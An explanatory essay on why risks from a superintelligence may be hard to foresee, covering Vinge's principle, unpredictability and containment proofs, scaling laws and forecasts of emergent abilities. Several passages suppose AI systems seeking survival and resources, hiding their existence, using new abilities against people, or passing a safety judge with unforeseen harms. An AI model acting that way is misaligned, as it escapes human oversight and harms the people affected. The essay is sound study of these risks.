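# Unforeseen risks from superintelligence in scientific research, social influence and human rights

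## What superintelligence means and what there is to foresee

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science and social skill. Writers now use the word almost entirely for artificial intelligence (AI), though an enhanced biological brain could also qualify. People who worry about such a system usually begin with dangers they can already describe, such as engineered diseases or attacks on computer networks. But a system better than any human at research and at dealing with people might also cause harm in ways no human has thought of, and its victims might not notice. How well anyone can foresee such harm depends partly on what counts as superintelligence.

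### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three of these fields: creative work in science, wisdom, and skill in dealing with people. The definition concerns only performance, so a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it was conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks; nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community, for instance.

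By 2014 he had broadened the wording. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote the later version, which he offered "tentatively": an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version drops the three named fields and the comparison with the best humans. Read literally, it sets a lower standard without the word "best", though "greatly exceeds" probably makes up most of the difference. Losing the list matters more for anyone thinking about surprises, because "virtually all domains" includes research and social skill but a reader can pass over the phrase without picturing either. The early wording leads the reader to picture a machine that is a better scientist than anyone alive and also better with people.

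Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Its rough yardstick is that an ASI would reliably do better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on it for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take a tenth of the time or less.

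That is a stricter standard than Bostrom's, which compares a superintelligence with individual brains. The difference affects how well people could check such a system. A research community might still be able to examine the system's work piece by piece if it outperformed every individual but not every institution. If it outperformed whole research fields, there would be no larger body of human expertise to turn to.

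Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is the wrong goal. They point out that people disagree about what the term means, and they question whether humans are general either. They would rather have AI specialise, and learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Most of the worry about surprises would still apply under this goal. A system that was superhuman at chemistry and another that was superhuman at persuasion could surprise people in both fields, whether or not anyone called the pair general.

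Superhuman skill in a single field is not superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was clever only at chess and not vastly better than the best players even there. Chess programs have since become far stronger than the best human players. In November 2020 one of them, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura while two pawns down. Yet a system can be far stronger than people overall and still have weak spots that people find easily. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that another leading program, Stockfish, misjudges. White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A human can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish,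 which relies on searching deep into possible sequences of moves, rates White as clearly winning.

### AI in December 2026

AI in December 2026 is above expert level in some fields and uneven in others, and it is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that leading systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks, a profile usually called "jagged". The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and models have since done some of what the experts then ruled out, including original mathematics, but they remain uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged in early December that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the intelligence but had become less useful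 in many ways. Experts disagree about how long this unevenness will last. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this unlikely, because the new evidence behind the forecast is about automating AI research and does not settle whether progress there would carry over to other fields.

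### How developers train and test a language model

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. They then refine it by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Before release, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system can do or tends to do.

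Developers do not program a model's abilities by hand, so they find out what it can do largely by trying it, and they try what occurs to them. A model can also behave differently in use from how it behaved in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difference the evaluation gap. It found that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice and do not reliably predict its risks.

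### Three questions

Anyone who tries to foresee the risks of a superintelligence has three questions to answer:

1. Which abilities will the system have?
2. What could the system, or the people who use it, do with them?
3. Would people recognise the harm, before it happened or after?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Suppose a café owner hires a bookkeeper, knowing that the bookkeeper can pay bills and edit the accounts. With a little thought, the owner can also work out that the bookkeeper could pay a supplier who does not exist. But a false invoice for "equipment maintenance" looks like any other invoice, and the owner may approve the same one every month for years. Another owner, who has never heard of invented suppliers, might still catch a cruder thief when the wages fail to clear.

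The café owner can hire an auditor who knows more about fraud than the bookkeeper does. No human could fill that role in checking a superintelligence.

Parts of the first question already have fairly safe answers. Genewein and colleagues note that people can copy software exactly, including its memories, that it runs faster on faster machines, and that copies can share what each has learned. Any superintelligence made of software would have these advantages. The researchers also expect the laws of physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations to limit it, so it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they decline to promise that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. These advantages and limits still leave a wide range of possible abilities.

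It is harder to list the uses of an ability than to identify the ability. In 2003 Bostrom listed some technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, including advanced weapons, self-copying space probes and fine control over human moods and motives. He expected many others "of which we are as yet clueless". His list covers what humans had already imagined, but an agent may have strategies that humans cannot imagine or search through, which some writers call cognitive uncontainability.

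### Ability, tendency and harm

Discussions of AI risk often confuse what a system can do, what it tends to do (its propensity), and what happens to people as a result. When a bookkeeper steals from an employer, access to the accounts is the ability, dishonesty is the tendency, and the missing money is the harm.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the most productive arrangement, but a bias about age or gender makes its assignments consistently unfair or inefficient. An employer who tested it only on cases where age and gender played no part would find nothing wrong.

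Tendencies also follow a different mathematical pattern from abilities. In the standard model of test results, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An over-cautious chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so only a moderate attitude to risk leads to the best option. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one. The resulting chance of success is high while the tendency stays within an ideal band and drops off on both sides.

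They tested the model on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other. Tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and tendency and ability together predicted it better than either alone. This is encouraging for foresight, but the researchers measured four tendencies, all chosen beforehand, including a preference for red over blue and a readiness to answer without knowing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a single model, notes that unsafe tendencies often emerge unpredictably as models grow, and that realistic tests for them are hard to build.

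An AI system with no harmful tendencies of its own can still cause harm if a user intends it to. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that the same skill lets a model tutor a chemistry student and help someone do damage. A newer model can therefore be both more capable and more dangerous than an older one. Whether it does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting, and testing the model alone misses most of that.

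### Known and unknown unknowns

The usual terms for gaps in foresight come from a press briefing in early 2002. A journalist told Donald Rumsfeld, then the US secretary of defense, that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing known unknowns from unknown unknowns, a distinction he later explained at more length in *Known and Unknown*. Known unknowns are gaps that people know about, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Unknown unknowns are gaps that people do not know they have. His example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers used airliners as missiles.

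He had heard a version of the idea in the late 1990s, on a commission that studied the threat from ballistic missiles. Its members worried that when some intelligence briefers had no information about an activity, they concluded that it was not happening. Some countries' missiles turned out to be more advanced than expected. AI testers can make the same mistake if they take clean results as proof that a system is harmless.

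Applied to AI, a known unknown is a risk that people have thought of but do not yet understand or cannot yet measure. An unknown unknown is a risk that nobody has thought of, so no test or estimate covers it. Yu and colleagues sort risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. They add a category that Rumsfeld left out of his reply, the unknown known, which is a problem that one group of researchers has documented and another has overlooked. For example, machine learning specialists have long known that models do worse on data unlike their training data, yet the people who design safety tests rarely check for this. Researchers can close such a gap by reading existing papers, but they cannot find unknown unknowns that way because nobody has written about them.

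Nobody can give a current example of an unknown unknown, since naming one makes it a known unknown. The only examples are past ones, and hindsight makes some of those look easier to foresee than they were. Mowshowitz expects AI to gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", and thinks only some of them will seem obvious afterwards.

Whether a danger counts as foreseen also depends on how precisely someone describes it. The possibility that a superintelligence might invent a dangerous technology is a known unknown, and Bostrom had published the general point by 2003. The particular technology may still be an unknown unknown. A government could add "unforeseen inventions" to its risk register, but its testers would still not know what to look for.

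## Predicting the actions of a more capable agent

A tester who cannot list every danger might instead try to predict what a superintelligence would do and check its plans for harm. This is difficult even for a tester who knows the system's goals, because predicting all of its actions would require being as capable as the system.

### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with artificially boosted intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but still has to think of every clever thing the character does.

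*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia about AI, states that in any field too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If Deep Blue's programmers had known before each turn exactly where it would move, any of them could have played those moves against the world champion themselves. None of them could play at that level, so building a program that could meant giving up the ability to predict its exact moves.

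Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would play to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being unsure of a more capable agent's actions and fairly sure of the result.

Uncertainty about a more capable agent's actions differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose a spectator writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that looks bad probably is bad if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the spectator has probably missed something.

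The principle does not apply to very simple games. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can play it perfectly, so no machine can find a better move. Arbital also limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". One reader objected, correctly, that a person could predict every move by carrying out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

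### Predicting a game and predicting its moves

The Elo system, which rates human players and chess programs on a single scale, shows how far apart confidence in the result and confidence in the moves can be. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, then for the stronger player:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.91, and one rated 800 points above has about 0.99, which could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

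Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, which would be a good success rate. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then one in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Even a spectator who was right 90% of the time would guess all 40 moves in only about 1.5% of games. This calculation assumes that guesses are independent, which they are not, and ignores forced moves. But a spectator can be 99% sure who will win and still have almost no chance of predicting the whole game.

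Very strong human players also miss many of a superhuman program's moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested four top grandmasters on positions from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position, AlphaZero moved its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board, whereas most players would capture a piece or pawn to press an attack near the enemy king. The grandmasters at first found 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of AlphaZero's moves. After studying its calculations, they scored 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% on new positions that called for the same ideas.

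The researchers picked positions with ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, so the grandmasters would probably choose the same moves as AlphaZero more often in ordinary play. Each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, and the smallest improvement was one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped. Still, the results suggest that people can learn some ideas from a superhuman program but remain far from predicting its moves. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

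### Strategies that humans cannot imagine

*Cognitive uncontainability*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), concerns strategies that people do not think of at all, rather than ones they consider and wrongly reject, as a grandmaster might reject the right move. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the field. For example, a novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not tip the board over.

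In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that humans do not know in a strategy that humans would not recognise in advance as a winning one. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone explained it or switched the machine on. They did not know the principle an air conditioner relies on, which is that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure and releases heat when it condenses at high pressure.

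People can ask to see an ordinarily uncontainable agent's plan and judge it then, but they could read a strongly uncontainable agent's whole plan and still not know what the plan would do. A medieval committee that approved every drawing it thought harmless would approve an air conditioner, but also a weapon that relied on equally unfamiliar physics.

How likely a more capable agent is to find strategies that people did not foresee depends on how rich the domain is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a rich domain as one where extra computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can explore all of it. Guessing the combination of a perfect lock is not rich either, because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, so a superintelligence might do little better than a patient human. Rich domains, which probably include human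 psychology, are also more likely to have rules that nobody has discovered.

In such a field, people cannot safely assume a low limit on what a better strategist could achieve. Arbital compares this to 10th-century thinkers trying to predict the limits of 20th-century technology. Their brains were much like ours, so the gap came mostly from accumulated knowledge. A superintelligence would also reason better than we do, although modern humans know far more about nature's basic rules than 10th-century people did.

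An agent can surprise people without being smarter than them overall. Yudkowsky points out that a less capable system could search a part of a rich domain that humans find hard to explore. Simple games offer less protection against surprises than they appear to, because every computer is also part of the real world. His example is a noughts-and-crosses program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

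### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn Vinge's principle into a proof. He wanted to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
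2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 2 is sound for chess, where making a decision only means naming a move. It fails for tasks that need physical skill, since a nurse might predict every cut a surgeon makes without being able to make one. But Yampolskiy's argument is about decisions, not physical skill, so this exception barely weakens it.

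Step 3 is more doubtful, because predicting a choice does not always require the ability to work it out. A student with a stolen answer sheet can predict and write down every answer the professor will give without understanding any of the mathematics. Similarly, someone might predict an AI system's decision by running a copy of its program or checking a record of what it did in an identical case. But such a record does not help with a new case, just as the answer sheet does not help in a new exam, and running a copy of the program is machine aid. The proof is therefore most convincing for an unaided human trying to predict decisions in new situations.

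Even if the proof in *Unpredictability of AI* holds, it shows only that a person will fail to predict at least one of a more capable agent's decisions. The journal version's subtitle refers to "accurately predicting all actions", and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance. Predicting 999 decisions out of 1,000 would be consistent with his proof. The proof also does not rule out predicting classes of outcome, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they expected it to win. The safety risk depends largely on whether the decisions people fail to predict are harmful.

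*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that an agent becomes harder to predict as the gap between its model of the world and the predictor's model widens. Acting well in a complicated world requires a good model of it, so more intelligent agents will generally have better models. To predict such an agent's choice, a person has to work out what the agent's model implies about each option while relying on a worse model.

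That is persuasive as a tendency, but the essay also concludes that prediction is impossible once the gap in capability is large enough, and this does not follow for every choice. Two people with very different models of the weather can both take an umbrella. A worse model leads to a wrong prediction only when the better model would lead to a different choice, but unfortunately those are also the cases where the agent's extra intelligence matters.

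### Learning from past behaviour

People who cannot out-think a system might still learn its habits by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much observers could predict this way. They assume that a system has correctly learned the effects of its actions in one setting and always picks the option it expects to work best. They call the system weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

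The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Past data show how patients with each level of blood pressure fare on each treatment, and the system has learned these figures correctly. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. The data do not show how people who normally have a different level would respond to treatment at that level. In one model of the disease that fits the data perfectly, B would work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. In another that fits just as well, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot rule out either choice.

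Watching the system in more settings narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that something has changed, and the nature of the change is completely unknown, its past behaviour cannot rule out any action. A system can be unpredictable even if it is no cleverer than its observers, simply because they do not know how it models the world.

Researchers may learn more by looking inside the system. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be identified in the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. People and machines that study the same problem may therefore arrive at some of the same ideas, which would give people a starting point for understanding the rest.

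### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, a quantity that the researchers Itti and Baldi introduced. As *Novelty or Surprise?* explains, an observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world, sees some data D, and updates the probability to P(M|D). The surprise is the divergence between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

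surprise = sum over all M of P(M|D) × log₂[P(M|D) / P(M)]

Suppose a spectator thinks a chess program is equally likely to play at club level or far above any human. After one brilliant move, the spectator thinks the higher level is 90% likely. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the move had not changed the spectator's beliefs, the surprise would have been zero.

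An event can be improbable without being surprising in this sense. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* gives the example of a television showing random static. Any particular pattern of dots is extremely unlikely, but once viewers realise there is no signal, they learn nothing new from the next pattern. Similarly, someone who already knows that Deep Blue is strong may fail to guess its move and learn little about its strength from seeing it.

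The measure is less helpful for unknown unknowns because it tracks changes in the probabilities of hypotheses the observer already has, and the 11th-century householder has no hypothesis about refrigeration. Observers can also calculate it only after seeing what happened. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb for estimating surprise beforehand is that it grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, but he gives no measurements to support this.

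### Why no general test for harm can exist

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no test can determine, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. With such a test, a regulator might not need to predict each action. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program with a given input will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

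No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If such a test existed, we could use it to determine whether any given program halts. We would write a new program that first runs the original in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when the original halts. But Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether every program halts.

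Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, as opposed to what its code looks like. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. This applies to whether a program ever prints the letter X and, if harm can be defined exactly, to whether it ever harms anyone.

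*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers want to check particular programs, not all possible ones. Engineers have verified an operating system, although no method can verify every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

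Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs can pass such checks, but doubt that this helps with superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as input. CSER replies that a superintelligence's builders could design it not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is impossible to predict. CSER's reply defeats the claim that mathematics rules out a safe design, but does not show that anyone could check a real superintelligence. CSER itself warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences.

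The busy beaver problem is to find the longest time a simple machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, leaving aside machines that never stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate how hard it can be to check even very small programs, since about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved at the time. Allen Brady, who solved the four-state case, had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer.

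*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the value is 47,176,870 steps, and a computer checked the proof. The proof settles the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines. No general method worked on thirteen of them, so these needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs for more than 10^51 steps before it falls into an endless loop. The researchers also knew of six-state machines whose behaviour they could not settle. A 25-state machine can encode Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and it stops only if the conjecture is false. People can therefore settle many cases that no general method covers, but the work can become very hard even for tiny programs.

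In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for building AI from parts already proven safe. They note that an ordinary neural network always stops because it takes a fixed number of steps to produce each output. If its inputs have a fixed size, a checker could in principle try them all, but even a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, has more than 10^90 possible values.

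Melo and colleagues suggest adding a judge, a separate program that inspects each output and replaces any it finds unacceptable with a harmless default. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. This is a serious problem for unforeseen harms, because a judge built around known dangers could approve the plans for an unknown one.

### What remains predictable

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology now felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yampolskiy quotes several people who thought this went too far. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. He suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Such limits are only as reliable as the science behind them, but if that science is right, even a very clever agent should not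 be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged.

A superintelligence would also be limited in how far ahead it could predict. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) shows that finite precision restricts long-range prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, and greater intelligence does not remove them. The paper also proves that an algorithmic agent cannot always verify how far ahead it can predict.

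Bostrom, replying to Vinge, was willing to predict more. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought economics would explain some of their behaviour. He also thought the values of a superintelligence's creators would largely determine what the world became, so people could list a fairly small number of likely futures. That last prediction assumes the creators succeed in giving the system their values.

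Bostrom's prediction about space fits instrumental convergence, the broader idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose. An agent with almost any aim will do better with more energy and materials, and it will usually fail if someone switches it off. Similarly, people who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

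The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a superintelligence need not care about its own survival or want to dominate, because it would not be a product of natural selection. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) answers that it could learn the need for survival from humans. The argument that survival and resources are useful for many goals also does not depend on evolution, though how strongly it applies depends on the system's goals and how long it pursues them. Even where the argument holds, it can only be used to predict that a system will seek resources, and not how it will get them.

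Large-scale patterns can also be easier to predict than details. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some automata, the only known way to find out what each cell will do is to run every step. They replaced blocks of cells with single larger cells and found that the simplified version could be predictable even when the original was not. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. An investor might likewise predict that an AI-run factory will cut its costs, but not that it will do so by dumping waste in the river and harming people who live downstream.

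Outcomes can also be hard to predict once people start to react. In chess, the rules stay the same and the opponent can only move pieces. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a capable AI system used on a large scale would create situations with no precedent in past data. People would change their behaviour because they knew about the system, and its predictions would also affect what they did. Someone could therefore be confident that a superintelligence would reach its goal and still know little about how it would leave everyone else.

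People would not need to foresee every ability of a superintelligence if they could study new ones in time. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that human experts could eventually do whatever a superintelligence did, though they might need centuries, so people could examine an unexpected ability and work out its risks. Grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, which lends this some support, but they had the program's calculations in front of them, and AlphaZero was not trying to hide anything. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also assume that a superintelligence might conceal its existence and do in seconds what takes humans months or years, so people might not begin to study an ability until the system had already used it against them.

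## Forecasting which abilities AI will gain, and when

Before training a large language model, developers can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text on average. They are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do. Outside forecasters have also made large errors, in recent years mostly because abilities arrived sooner than they expected.

### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token a 25% chance, the loss is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If it gave that token a 100% chance, the loss is zero. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

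Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the average falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. If C is the computing power, and developers divide it well between a larger model and more text, then:

average loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Researchers estimate the constant C₀ from small models. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to about 1.8, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise from about 14% to 17%. Some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues measured held over a ten-million-fold range. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later added a minimum possible loss, since even a perfect predictor cannot always guess the next word.

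OpenAI used a curve of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to the GPT-4 technical report, researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show which tasks the model will master, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a certain type of sum. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and a larger model, which has learned to do these sums, gives it 90%. This improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00045, which is too little to notice on the loss curve. Slightly better prediction of commas could have lowered the loss by the same amount.

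Developers can sometimes forecast how well a model will perform a particular task if they choose the task beforehand and test smaller models on it. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Performance was harder to predict on a test of hindsight neglect, the mistake of judging a bet by its outcome rather than by whether it was sensible at the time. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

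### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which performance seemed to jump as models grew. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

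In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM, which took roughly eight times as much computing power to train, did better than guessing. A forecaster who had extrapolated from the results of GPT-3 and its smaller versions would have expected PaLM to fail.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums in which most digits were correct, its scores rose smoothly with the model's size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities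 suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

Steady improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden leap to anyone who sees only the final score. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^10. When p is 0.50, the model finishes about one task in 1,000, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11% to 60%.

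This reply is convincing about what happens inside many models, and it gives forecasters something useful to measure. But people who use a model usually need the whole task done, so for them the jump from 11% to 60% is real, even though p rose smoothly. A payroll program that is 95% correct may pay nobody, and a burglar who can pick only nine of the ten locks between the street and the safe can't reach the money.

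It is also hard to forecast p precisely enough. If a developer expects p to be between 0.85 and 0.95, the chance of finishing the task could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A developer can also measure p only after choosing the task, dividing it into steps and deciding what counts as a correct step, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues explained jumps on existing tests.

Researchers have since used the idea to look for abilities before they show up in ordinary scores. Hu and colleagues (2024) had small models attempt each problem a huge number of times, which let them measure success rates far below 1%, and used the results to predict how well a larger model would write code. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the jump in ability then came at a smaller model size. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times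 as much computing power would have the ability. That range is useful for planning the next model, but companies often increase computing power by more than that.

### Warning signs during training

Forecasters can also watch a single model as it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions Agnes Porteous once, a model with this ability will predict "Porteous" after the next "Agnes". Models usually gain the ability suddenly, but they first develop a simpler component that tracks which token came just before each token. Howe used the appearance of this component as an early warning of induction.

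In the main experiment, Howe trained 45 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented language. Thirty had the same design and training settings and differed only in their random starting points. Counting false alarms requires models that never gain the ability, so Howe built the other 15 so that they could not learn induction. Ten of these trained on text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction.

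The 30 models learned induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models learned it, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be an exact match). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. An alarm based on the model's loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the models were already starting to learn induction.

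Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it further. It predicted a 300-step window for each one, and the ability appeared within that window in all 10 wider models and in 9 of the 10 models that learned a different language. The rule did not raise an alarm for any of the models that were unable to learn induction.

Howe deliberately produced the false alarms by designing a language in which keeping track of the previous token was useful in its own right, so models developed the component whether or not they could go on to learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. A stricter alarm, which also required the first slight signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in these ten and a median warning of 1,900 steps for the models that did learn it.

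The gap between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Howe tested a range around that figure on five new models, and all five fell within it, though nobody knows why the proportion is so steady.

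Howe went further than earlier work on warning signs by counting false alarms and committing to predictions in advance. But the work covers one ability, mostly in tiny models, and researchers already knew which component came first, which nobody knows for most abilities that worry people. A company training its largest model also has only one run to watch, and no similar models that cannot gain the ability.

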